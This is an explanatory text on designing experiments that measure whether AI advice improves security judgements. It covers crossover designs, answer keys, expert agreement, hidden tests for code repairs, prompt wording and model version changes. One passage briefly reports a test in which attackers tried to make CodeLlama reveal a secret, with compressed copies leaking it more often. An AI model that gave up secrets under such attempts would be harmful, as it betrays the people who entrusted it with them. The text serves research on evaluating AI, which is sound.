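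The weakness of this design is that chance can leave one group more skilled than the other. Suppose 40 people judge 20 threats each, and their underlying accuracy varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimated effect then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 4.5 points, so a real benefit of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. About half the variance in the estimate comes from differences in skill.

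A short test before assignment helps make the groups comparable. The guidelines recommend measuring security expertise and familiarity with AI first, then randomising separately within each level, at least in studies of fewer than 500 people. Researchers can also adjust the final scores for the test scores. If the two correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance between people, which improves precision about as much as recruiting 50% more people.

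### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, each participant does some cases with the AI and others without it. The smallest useful version has two groups and four cases:

| | Case 1 (real) | Case 2 (fabricated) | Case 3 (real) | Case 4 (fabricated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | With AI | With AI | Alone | Alone |
| Group 2 | Alone | Alone | With AI | With AI |

Researchers measure how far the group with the AI leads the other group on cases 1 and 2, do the same for cases 3 and 4, and average the two leads. Suppose the AI adds 8 points to accuracy and group 1 is 5 points more skilled. Group 1 has both advantages on the first two cases and leads by 13 points. Group 2 has the AI on the last two cases and leads by 3. The average of 13 and 3 is 8, the true effect. The effect of practice also cancels out, because both groups have had the same amount of practice at each stage.

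Testing each person both with and without the AI can make the estimate much more precise. If the 40 people in the earlier example judged ten threats with the AI and ten without, the standard error would fall from about 4.5 points to 3.2, provided the AI helped everyone about equally. A study with separate groups would need nearly 80 people in total to match that.

The typical failure is carry-over, in which working with the AI changes how people later work without it. If a chatbot explains branch protection on case 1, that explanation also helps with any later case that requires understanding it. Suppose group 1 keeps 4 points of benefit after losing the AI. Group 2's lead on the last two cases then drops from 3 to −1, and the average falls from 8 to 6. Researchers can't detect the mistake from the results, because an effect of 6, a skill gap of 7 and no carry-over would produce the same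 13 and −1.

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) recommends that researchers who use such designs report how much carry-over their conclusions can withstand. In this example, the estimate is the true effect minus half the carry-over. The true effect would be zero only if using the AI made people 12 points worse afterwards, so the conclusion that the AI helps is fairly safe, but the estimate of how much it helps is not. Researchers can also analyse the first half alone as a separate-groups study, which carry-over cannot affect, and keep cases that depend on the same fact in the same half. Crossovers suit short, unrelated cases, such as reported emails, better than related ones, such as 20 threats to one system.

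Some researchers avoid carry-over by having everyone work without the tool first. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of 32 people negotiating with an AI, had all participants do the baseline tasks before they used a new visual aid, and defends this order as more rigorous for its purpose. This order keeps the tool from affecting the baseline, but any improvement from practice then makes the tool look more helpful than it is, while fatigue makes it look less helpful.

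### Answer first, then revise

Participants can also judge a case alone, see the AI's advice on it and then decide whether to change their answer. This compares the same person's answers to the same case before and after the advice, so differences in skill or case difficulty can't explain a change. It also shows whether each change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The main problem with having people answer before they see the AI's advice is anchoring. They tend to stay near their first answer, so the advice may influence them less than if they had seen it from the start. Other effects make the advice look more useful than it is. People who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer, and a second look can correct mistakes without any advice. A control group that revises without advice can measure the effect of the second look. If accuracy rises from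 70% to 78% with advice and from 70% to 73% with only a second look, the advice adds about 5 points. The design also doesn't suit some workplaces, because many security tools display the AI's verdict before the analyst has formed a view.

### Several aids at once

Mbaka and Tuma divided 41 students into four groups, which had ChatGPT, the diagram, both or neither. This design uses participants efficiently, because all 41 help to estimate the effect of each aid. The students who had only ChatGPT can also be compared with those who had only the diagram, which tests the AI directly against another aid.

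But each group had only about ten students, too few to show whether one aid changes the effect of the other. ChatGPT seemed to help students without the diagram and hinder those with it, and its effect on d′ differed by 0.9 between the two. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 0.1 to 1.7, or from negligible to very large. According to the guidelines, testing such an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect of a single aid. Adding a search engine as a third aid would have left about five students in each of eight groups. A small study is better off comparing only the two or three combinations that people might actually use.

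### Working alone and then with a model

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which the same people worked with and without a language model. In the first, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged six emails, three alone and three with a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in random order. Half the emails were phishing, fraudulent messages that try to trick the reader into giving something away. In the second, 24 people with a computing background, none of them professional analysts, judged whether records of network traffic showed an intrusion. They all judged two samples alone and then two with GPT-4.

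| | Person alone | Person with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: precision | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Phishing: recall | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Phishing: F1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Intrusion: precision | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Intrusion: recall | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Intrusion: F1 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Practice could explain part of the intrusion result. To limit fatigue, Tariq and colleagues had everyone work alone first, so people were more experienced by the time they had the model. If the same two samples always came second, those samples may also have been easier. Practice is a weaker explanation for the phishing result, because the order was random and people with the chatbot scored higher at every point in the sequence.

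Phishing scores also rose from the first email to the last in both orders. Tariq and colleagues take this as a sign that working with the model taught people something they could later use alone. That may be true, but the improvement could also have come from practice, since those people had already judged three emails by the time they worked alone. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a group that judged all six emails alone.

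Thirty-four people judging three emails each make 102 unaided judgements, about half of them on phishing. But the published scores for people alone, to the decimals given, fit 93 phishing emails caught out of 102, a total that requires counting all six emails each person judged. The scores most likely include the first answers people gave before they consulted the chatbot. If so, the experiment would be partly a crossover and partly an answer-then-revise study. The intrusion scores have the same feature, which would spread some of the benefit of practice across both sides of the comparison.

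The phishing gain is small, roughly four judgements out of 102, and could easily be chance. People with the chatbot caught 49 of 52 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 15 of 50 legitimate ones. At their unaided rates, they would have caught about 47 and wrongly flagged about 17.

For the intrusion task, the changes people made after reading the model's advice are better evidence. Out of 48 judgements, they corrected 14 wrong answers and abandoned five right ones. Practice on earlier samples can't explain a change of mind about the same sample, although looking at it a second time might.

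In each experiment, people with the model had a higher F1 than people alone or the model alone. This suggests synergy, but the experiments had too few cases to show whether people improved on the model. The scores for the model alone are consistent with a single pass through six emails and four traffic samples. If Llama had wrongly flagged one legitimate email instead of two, its F1 would have been 0.86, higher than the 0.84 for people who used it.

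### Autonomous agents in a live competition

In a capture-the-flag competition, contestants break into deliberately flawed systems or decode files to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Finding the flag proves success, so scoring needs no judgement. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues held a 24-hour competition on a university campus, and 41 of the 95 competitors joined the study. The researchers also gave the 17 challenges to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, runs commands and reads the results without human help. The challenges were new, so no agent could have seen a published solution during training.

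Tang and colleagues paired four agent programs with three Claude models and gave each of the 12 combinations up to three attempts at a challenge, within a spending limit. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours of running time and for less than $100. The same agent program scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. All three models are now well behind the best available.

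This is a good demonstration of what an AI can do alone, but the human teams also had access to AI. Participants could use a chatbot that ran the same Claude models, and 38 of them did. The study therefore compares autonomous agents mainly with people who could use AI, and it cannot show whether the chatbot helped them. Participants with little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI often scored well. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI can fill gaps in knowledge, but those participants may simply have been more capable or determined.

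The second-place result also came from the best of 12 combinations, chosen after scoring. Naming one combination before scoring would give a fairer estimate for an organisation that has to choose an agent in advance.

Tang and colleagues then asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and giving occasional hints. They solved two more, which would have put them first. A hint clearly helped in one case, where the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display and the human steered it towards reading the code instead. But the exercise had no control to show how much the person added. The agent retried only the challenges it had failed, so its score could not fall. Giving it the same extra time on those five without a human would have shown how much of the gain came from the hints.

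### One novice and 29 earlier competitors

Researchers short of participants may be tempted to replace the control group with results from an earlier event. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student, a co-author of the paper, who had worked in IT for about six years but had never entered a hacking competition. The student used an AI agent to try five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. Schachner and Wachter compared the results with a survey of 29 people who had already tried those challenges.

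The student solved four of the five challenges. The student took one hour on one of them, compared with an average of 2.3 hours among the survey respondents, but seven hours on another, compared with an average of 1.8. Only one of four respondents had solved the challenge that the student failed.

None of this shows what the AI contributed, because nobody knows how the student would have done without it. The student's six years in IT might have been enough for some of the challenges, and the student had already practised on challenges from a different competition. The respondents make a poor control group. They volunteered through the competition's online chat, and for two of the challenges, everyone who reported on the challenge had solved it, which suggests that successful competitors were more likely to answer. They also reported their own times. Only 31% had no experience of using AI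 in their work, so the comparison is not between AI and no AI. Schachner and Wachter sensibly declined to run significance tests on a single person and treated the project mainly as a study of how a novice learns.

Earlier results make a better comparison when researchers collected them under controlled conditions and kept the original answers. Doria and colleagues reused answers from a reverse-engineering experiment that met both criteria. They were also scoring the AI alone, so they did not need to match new participants to the old ones. A study of people working with AI needs comparable groups, and randomly assigning participants from a single pool is the only dependable way to get them.

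## Building a set of cases with known answers

A study can have perfectly matched groups and still produce a misleading result if its answers are wrong. Fixing the ground truth is slow work, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Collect candidate cases from the kind of work the study is about.
2. Select or write harmless cases that resemble the real ones.
3. Ask at least two outside experts to label every case without seeing the proposed answers.
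4. Measure how far the experts agree.
5. Settle each disagreement, or drop the case.
6. Try the cases on a few people to find out how hard they are.
7. After the study, re-examine the answers that participants or the AI disputed.

### Where the answers come from

| Source of truth | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Emails, alerts, threats to a planned system | Experts disagree, or share the same mistake |
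| Cases fabricated to be false | Threats to a planned system | The case may be true under conditions its author did not consider |
| Tests that a machine runs | Repairs to code, working attacks | The tests cover only what somebody thought to test |

Expert judgement can cover almost any case, but it is expensive. Fabricating cases is cheaper because the author builds in the reason the threat fails, and so already knows the answer. This method supplies only harmless cases, so experts still have to confirm the cases where the threat is real. Machine tests produce the same result every time, but they need a system that can be run. A successful attack shows that a flaw is real, but a failed one doesn't show that the system is safe, because the attack may have been poorly attempted.

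### Choosing real cases

Public collections of vulnerable code often leave out the context needed to judge their cases. Most consist of functions, which are short blocks of code that do one job, each labelled as vulnerable or not. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined the most popular collections and found that for more than 90% of functions, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. One function, from a machine-learning library, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program, and the program crashes if that number is zero. An attacker can exploit this only if the rest of the program lets a zero through, and the collection doesn't include the rest of the program.

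Many of the labels are also wrong. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a 2023 audit by Croft and colleagues, who found that 20% to 71% of labels were inaccurate, depending on the collection, and that many entries were duplicates. Researchers who take cases from these collections need to relabel them and add the missing context.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes an automated code review system that states the condition under which each flaw it reports would be real. Researchers can add context to cases for human participants in the same way. They write down the condition that decides the answer, then check that participants can find out from their materials whether it holds.

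### Making harmless cases look like real ones

Participants may be able to spot harmless cases from their wording alone. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program on only the word counts of each function. It scored about as well as the best published systems for finding vulnerabilities, which suggests that those systems could also have scored well without analysing what the code does. The same could happen with threats if the real ones come from a carefully edited catalogue and the researchers write the false ones hastily. To check, researchers can show the threats to a few people without the system description and ask them to guess which are real. If they do much better than chance, the wording shows which threats are real.

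Matched pairs are the best protection. For code, each pair consists of a vulnerable function and the same function after its repair. Some benchmarks use these pairs, and on one of them, every model from small open ones up to GPT-4.1 mini scored between 49% and 54%. The models tended to give the same answer to both halves of a pair, so they got one right and the other wrong. For threats, the researcher can change one fact in the system description so that a real threat becomes impossible. Each participant should see only one half of a pair, since anyone who sees both can work out that one must be false.

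### Taking a fabricated threat apart

In Mbaka and Tuma's GitHub threat, an outsider without an account submits code. The answer key relies on branch protection rules, but the only stated assumption is that the attacker can reach the repository. A participant who imagines a repository without those rules could follow the key's own reasoning and answer "real".

The rules also do less than the key implies. GitHub's *About protected branches* gives these details:

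- Somebody has to create a rule, and it covers only the branches (parallel versions of the code) whose names match it.
- By default, a rule blocks only the deletion of a branch and "force pushes", which can overwrite other people's work. Requiring a review and limiting who may submit code are separate settings.
- Administrators are exempt unless the owners decide otherwise.
- Private repositories on the free plan do not have the feature.

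None of these gaps lets this attacker in. GitHub accepts changes to a repository only from people with write access, and someone without an account has none. So the answer in the key is right, but the reason given for it is incomplete. A marker who looked for "branch protection" in participants' explanations would mark down someone who gave the better reason.

The threat becomes true if the participant understands "attacker" or "submit" slightly differently. Someone who has stolen a developer's password has no privileges of their own, yet can change the code. On a public repository, anyone who opens a free account can usually propose a change, and some teams automatically test proposed code, which runs the attacker's code before anyone has approved it. The word "unauthenticated" rules out both readings, but the participant's answer then depends on noticing that word.

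A safer version would put the deciding facts among others in the system description, so that they don't stand out. The description might say that only the team's five developers have write access and that the team has set no branch protection rules. The false threat would then be that someone who has neither a GitHub account nor anyone else's password changes the code. Participants can work out that this person has no write access. To make the threat's real twin, the researcher adds that a developer's access token, which works like a password, is visible in a public log and that the attacker can use it.

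Spelling out the facts makes a case easier than much real work, where analysts often have to guess what a system's owners have set up. Researchers who want to keep some of that uncertainty can ask participants to write down their assumptions. They can then tell whether someone misjudged the intended threat or assessed a different one because of those assumptions.

### Labelling the cases and measuring agreement

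Two researchers built Mbaka and Tuma's list of threats, one with more than eight years of experience in threat analysis and the other with more than four in Kubernetes and cloud security. Two colleagues, a junior researcher and a senior one with over ten years of experience running experiments, then verified the answers. The pilot report includes no measure of how often the four agreed. Verifying a proposed answer is also a weaker check than labelling a case from scratch, because a plausible explanation is easy to accept. Mbaka's slides list researcher bias in creating the material among the limitations of this line of work.

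Outside experts should get the same material and wording as participants, with no hint of the intended answer. They should be allowed to answer "cannot tell" and say what is missing. If an expert needs a fact that isn't in the material, participants will need it too.

The usual measure of agreement between two experts is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two experts label 50 threats:

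| | Expert B: real | Expert B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: real | 20 | 6 |
| Expert A: harmless | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Expert A called 52% of the threats real and expert B called 48% real. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "real" about 25% of the time (0.52 × 0.48) and both would say "harmless" about 25% of the time, so they would agree on half the threats by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining half that they achieved:

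κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 50 threats, the 95% interval here runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

Kappa depends on the base rate, so it needs care when real problems are rare. Suppose each expert calls five of 50 alerts real, but they have only two of those in common. They agree on 44 alerts, or 88%, yet kappa is only 0.33, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time anyway. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers see what lies behind the figure. (Fleiss' kappa does a similar job for three or more experts.)

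Experts with similar training can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that their answers are right. Disagreement is often more informative. When experts disagree, they should compare their reasons, and if one of them knows a decisive fact, the researchers can add it to the case and ask someone new to label the revised version. A majority vote is a poor substitute for this comparison, because the expert in the minority may be the only one who has read the documentation.

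Some cases will stay in dispute, and a yes/no study has to drop them. The remaining cases are then clearer than the ones analysts see at work, and AI advice may have its largest effect, good or bad, on the unclear cases. A study should therefore report how many cases it dropped and why.

### Checking the difficulty

A case cannot show whether the AI helps if everyone gets it right or everyone guesses. In the pilot with 41 students, those with only ChatGPT accepted 9.4 of the ten real threats on average, which left almost no room for a better model to raise recall. Researchers should try the cases on people like the intended participants, both with and without the AI, and then exclude those people from the main study. A small trial can identify only the cases that are far too easy or far too hard. If 70% of people would get a case right, a trial with ten people could easily produce five correct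 answers or nine.

Difficulty also affects how to read a study that finds no effect. For example, Mbaka and colleagues had 98 students in two countries judge a mixture of actual and fabricated threats, and found no significant benefit from data flow diagrams. The students nevertheless found the diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram. Mbaka's slides describe performance with and without the data flow diagram as statistically equivalent. Equivalence is a stronger claim than no significant difference, because the data must rule out any effect larger than a margin the researchers set.

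If nearly all the threats were obvious, or nearly all were baffling, any aid would look useless. A study that reports equivalence should therefore give the share of students who judged each threat correctly, which would show whether the set had this problem.

### Hidden tests for repaired code

Biolo and colleagues have planned an experiment in which participants repair Python programs and a machine can mark the repairs. Each participant works on six programs, two for training and four that count towards the results. One group repairs the first and third of the four without AI and the second and fourth with it. The other group does the reverse.

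Each program comes with a flow chart of what it should do. Some of the visible tests check that the program still works, and others try one particular attack. The hidden tests, which Biolo and colleagues call ghost tests, run only once, and the participant never sees the result, so neither the participant nor the AI can adjust the code until it passes.

A fake fix, which passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw exploitable, can be simple. Suppose a program looks up an invoice by its number, and an attacker can type a database command after the number. The visible test uses a command containing the word DROP, which deletes data. A participant could block that word and pass the test, but an attacker could still use another command to read someone else's invoice. A hidden test that includes such a command would expose the fake fix. A proper repair would make the program treat whatever the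 user types as data, never as a command.

To enter the study, a program has to meet five conditions:

- Its type of flaw appears in one of two industry lists of serious weaknesses, the CWE Top 25 or the OWASP Top 10, and its code comes from a real open-source project.
- It fits in one Python file and needs only Python's standard library, because it has to run in a web browser.
- A person can repair it without AI within the time limit.
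- The flaw is open to attacks other than the one in the visible tests.
- No other program in the set needs the same kind of repair.

The hidden tests also have to pass correct repairs that the researchers have validated independently, and fail the original flawed code. The researchers could also write a few fake fixes and confirm that the tests catch them. The single-file condition keeps the experiment manageable, but it excludes flaws that arise from interactions between files. The condition about different repairs holds only among the four programs that count, since the two training programs have the same types of flaw as two of them.

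In a pilot, eight PhD students had up to 20 minutes per program. Each made two scored attempts with GPT-4o mini and two without it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 (56%) | 8 (50%) |
| Passed all security tests | 7 (44%) | 8 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

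Biolo and colleagues expected the AI to produce more fake fixes, but both fake fixes in the pilot came from attempts without it. The numbers are far too small to count against their hypothesis. If the AI made no difference, two fake fixes would still both occur with the AI or both without it about half the time. The two conditions also differ in security by only one attempt. In addition, more attempts with the AI ran out of time, and an unfinished repair cannot count as a fake fix.

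The definition of a fake fix needs tightening before the main study. The scoring formula currently counts any patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test, even a visible one. A participant who submits code while a visible test is failing knows that the repair is incomplete. The study should separately count patches that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one, because only these could deceive their authors.

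After the pilot, Biolo and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 minutes. For the main study, they plan to recruit 60 freelance developers through Upwork and offer them a choice of three small models. No results appear to be public as of December 2026.

Even good hidden tests err in one direction, by passing insecure patches. As Biolo and colleagues acknowledge, a patch that passes has resisted only the attacks they wrote. The problem is common in automated marking. They cite SWE-Bench+, a 2024 audit of a benchmark in which AI systems fix reported problems in real software. It found that 31% of the patches marked as successful had passed because of weak tests. An expert can estimate how many insecure patches got through by reading a random sample of those that passed.

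### Deliberately vulnerable applications

Some developers build applications with deliberate security flaws so that others can practise finding them. Because the developers list the flaws, the applications can also serve as an outside check on a threat analysis. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used AzureGoat, which has seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a mock bank with 63. They gave diagrams and descriptions of each to their own tool, which uses GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which doesn't use a language model. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

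The GPT-5 tool covered all seven flaws in AzureGoat, and Microsoft's tool covered four. On VulnBank, the GPT-5 tool covered 46 of the 63 flaws (73%) when given only a data flow diagram. It covered 58 (92%) when Adamov and colleagues gave it more documents and merged the results of two configurations. Microsoft's tool covered 35 (56%) and missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support.

These scores measure something like recall and ignore false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would score 100%. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable, but it means the list of flaws cannot show which threats are false, so an experiment on yes/no judgements would need harmless cases from elsewhere. To help check those cases, an expert can try each fabricated threat on the running application.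 The list also contains only known flaws, which in a practice application are mostly the ones its makers chose to teach.

The older alternative is to compare a tool's threats with those that people found. One expert's list may have gaps, so Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, built four reference lists representing both novices and experts. They compared these with 56 threat models that six AI tools produced for two systems that identify people by their physical features. The tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts had listed, so using only a novice's list as the ground truth would have overstated their performance.

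### Cases the model has already seen

A public case may be in a language model's training data, along with its answer. AzureGoat and VulnBank are both on GitHub, so GPT-5 may have learned about their flaws before Adamov and colleagues tested it. They renamed both applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise them from their structure. Biolo and colleagues take their programs from open-source projects, whose public history may include the correct repair. Mbaka and Tuma printed the GitHub threat in full, with its answer and explanation, and put the lists of threats for both systems online. A study that reuses those threats with a current model may be testing whether the model has memorised the answers.

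In an experiment with people, cases that were in the model's training data make it look more helpful than it would be on new problems at work. Researchers can check for this by running the model alone on the public cases and on newly written ones of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the public cases suggests that the model has memorized them. Cases newer than the training data avoid the problem, unless the model can find the answers online during the study.

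Answers can also leak through the task itself. According to SWE-Bench+ figures cited by Biolo and colleagues, 32.7% of successful patches involved a solution leaked in the problem report or the comments below it. Someone should read every document that participants might paste into the chatbot and remove anything that gives the answer away.

The safest approach is to write new cases and keep them private until the study is over. But if the answers stayed secret for good, nobody outside the team could check them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the study's cases once it ends and hold back a matched set for anyone who wants to repeat it.

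### When the answer key is wrong

Some errors in the answer key will survive all these checks, and they can hide a real benefit. Suppose a study has 20 cases and the key is wrong on two of them. On the 18 sound cases, the AI group is right 80% of the time and the control group 75%. On the other two, the AI detects what the experts missed, so 90% of the AI group gives the true answer, compared with 50% of the control group.

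| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 81% | 72.5% | 8.5 points |
| Accuracy according to the key | 73% | 72.5% | 0.5 points |

Two wrong answers in the key have removed nearly the whole effect. They would also make people appear to trust the AI too much, because the AI group followed advice that the key marks as wrong. With a planted error, by contrast, the researchers make the advice wrong on purpose and the key is right. The danger increases as models improve, because when a strong model's answer differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong.

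Researchers should recheck any case where most participants disagreed with the answer key, where the best participants did worse than the weakest, or where the AI working alone gave a different answer every time. Rechecking only the cases where the AI disagreed with the key would introduce bias, because every correction would favour the AI and any mistakes it shares with the key would stay hidden.

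To avoid this, the team can mix the suspect cases with a random selection of the others and give them all to experts who haven't seen them. The experts should see the arguments for both answers without knowing whether each came from the key, a participant or the AI. The team should write the rule for changing an answer into its plan before the study starts, and report the results under both the original and the corrected key.

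## Controlling what the AI says to each participant

Researchers mark everyone in a study against the same answer key, but two people in the same AI group may get very different advice. Suppose both are judging whether an outsider can submit code to a GitHub repository. One asks the chatbot whether the threat is feasible and reads about access rights. The other asks how an attacker would do it and gets a list of attack steps or a refusal. If the second person wrongly answers "real", the way they worded their question may have contributed to the error as much as the chatbot did.

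Advice can differ within a group for several reasons:

- People word their requests differently and leave out different facts.
- The model picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, which researchers call sampling. The same prompt can produce "real" on one run and "not real" on the next.
- The provider may update the model, or the hidden instructions that accompany it (the system prompt), without changing its name.
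- The model refuses some requests, particularly about attacks, and a small change of phrasing can decide whether it does.
- Earlier messages affect later answers, and some chatbots also remember previous conversations. If each participant sees the cases in a different order, each reaches the tenth case with a different history.

### Small changes to the prompt

Two studies of threat classification show how much the form of a request can affect a model's accuracy. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five commercial models to sort six threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. A threat could belong to several categories, so each model made 36 yes/no decisions with each type of prompt. Average accuracy was 63% when the prompt gave only instructions and the name of the threat, and 71% when it also contained four worked examples and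 the model could search the internet. The gain was about 14 decisions out of 180 across the five models, and some of it probably came from an example that closely resembled one of the test threats and had the same answer.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) gave the same six threats to eight small open models. The table shows how many of the 36 decisions one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, got right. The researchers set it to choose the most probable word every time, so random sampling did not affect its answers.

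| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat format | 24 | 20 |
| Plain text | 15 | 26 |

Adding the examples gained 11 decisions in one format and lost four in the other. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also observed that spacing and line breaks could change the results, although they designed the experiment to compare other things. The models they tested are far weaker than the ones most analysts would use in late 2026, and choosing a STRIDE category is a different task from deciding whether a threat is real. The effects may differ in size for newer models and other tasks, but researchers have no good reason to assume wording is harmless without testing it.

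Evidence from code review is closer to a real-or-harmless judgement. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and changed only the text around it. Some versions described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others changed how the prompt described the task, or told the model that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. The researchers measured how far verdicts shifted between reassuring and alarming versions. The average shift was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author.

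The alarming versions raised hits and false alarms by nearly the same amount, so they didn't make the models better at finding flaws. In signal detection terms, the wording mostly moved the models' criterion. A model that changed its answer to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the actual flaw.

If participants tend to ask alarming questions, the AI group may lean towards answering "real" partly because of how its members prompt. An example prompt can spread the same leaning through a whole group, because many participants will copy it. The example in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot asked whether a threat was correct, which sounds fairly neutral. Researchers who show an example should try several wordings on the model first.

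### When the model itself changes

Many security papers don't identify the model well enough for anyone to repeat the work. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers about language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one. The most widespread was model ambiguity, meaning too little detail to tell exactly which model the researchers used. It was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%), and none of them discussed it. Of the 72 papers, 23 (31.9%) were at least likely to have a problem with prompt sensitivity, such as using one fixed prompt for every model.

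To show why the exact version matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on detecting hateful posts that had identified its model only as "GPT-4". One version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%. The second version also wrongly flagged fewer posts, with a precision of 96% against 87%, because it had a higher threshold for calling a post hateful. The task wasn't security analysis, and the models worked without people, but readers of a security study that reported only "GPT-4" would face the same uncertainty about which version was used.

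Even the full name of an open model can be too vague, because distributors offer compressed copies that store its numbers less precisely. In another test by Evertz and colleagues, attackers tried to make CodeLlama reveal a secret. The uncompressed model revealed it in 18% of attempts, and the most heavily compressed copy from one distributor revealed it in 70%.

A model that changes during a study is worse, since the researchers may not notice the change. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They identified nine challenges from the interviews and rated how far each one arises from language models specifically. A rating of 1 means a familiar problem that language models make worse, 2 a familiar problem that the usual remedies don't fully solve, and 3 a problem that comes from the nature of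 language models.

| Challenge | What can go wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The tasks cover only part of the real activity | 1 |
| Control conditions | AI is so common that a fair "without AI" is hard to define | 2 |
| Recruitment | The people of interest are scarce, expensive or unreachable | 1 |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill keeps changing | 2 |
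| Intervention fidelity | The AI changes during the study | 3 |
| Interference | The control group uses AI, or learns from people who do | 2 |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know they have AI and act on what they expect of it | 2 |
| Documentation | Secrecy keeps out details that readers need | 1 |
| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to other models and later years | 1 |

Intervention fidelity is the degree to which participants receive the treatment the researchers planned, and it is the only challenge with the top rating. Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a language model can change during the study without notice, sometimes for only some of the participants. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install programming tools. One of these models later began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier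 version. The interviewee said that a team that misses such a change over a three-month study is "comparing apples and oranges".

Paskov and colleagues assigned the ratings using their own judgement, not a vote among the interviewees, who were mostly American and included only one person from an AI company. Still, the reasoning behind the top rating is sound. If the AI group and the control group take part during the same weeks, a model update leaves the comparison between them fair, but the result becomes an average over two models. The damage is greater if a team tests students in spring and practitioners in autumn, because any difference in how much the AI helped them could then come from the update rather than from experience.

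### A model that is right 80% of the time

Suppose 40 people each judge ten cases with a model whose advice is right on 80% of runs. At that accuracy, participants could have very different experiences depending on where the errors come from.

If errors are purely random, every participant has an 80% chance of good advice on every case. If the wording of prompts matters a great deal, the model might be right 95% of the time for 30 participants and only 35% of the time for the other 10, which still averages 80%. Or the model might always be right on eight of the cases and always wrong on the other two. The table gives the expected number of participants at each level of advice.

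| Cases with right advice | Errors by chance | Errors from prompts | Same two cases always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 8 | 0 |

When prompts cause the errors, about eight people in the AI group get mostly bad advice and 27 get almost perfect advice. If everyone copied the model, the standard deviation of their accuracy would be about 28 percentage points. It would be about 13 points if the errors occurred by chance, and zero if the model always got the same two cases wrong. People don't copy everything, so the real spread would be smaller, but it could easily exceed the differences in skill between participants. A larger spread makes the average effect harder to detect.

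In the third pattern, everyone gets the same bad advice on the same two cases, so the result depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. Only adding more cases, not recruiting more people, will reduce this dependence.

### Four ways to give the advice

Researchers can remove some of this variation by deciding how participants receive the advice.

| Form of help | What each participant gets | What the study estimates | What it gives up |
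|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed advice | The same saved text as everyone else | The effect of this advice | Follow-up questions and skill in prompting |
| Supplied prompt, live model | A new answer to a prompt the researchers wrote | The average effect of the advice this prompt produces | Skill in prompting, and identical advice |
| Free chat | A conversation of their own | The effect of access to this tool | Control over how good the advice is |
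| Agent | The findings of a program that investigates by itself | The effect of access to this agent | Control over the evidence it gathers and the time it takes |

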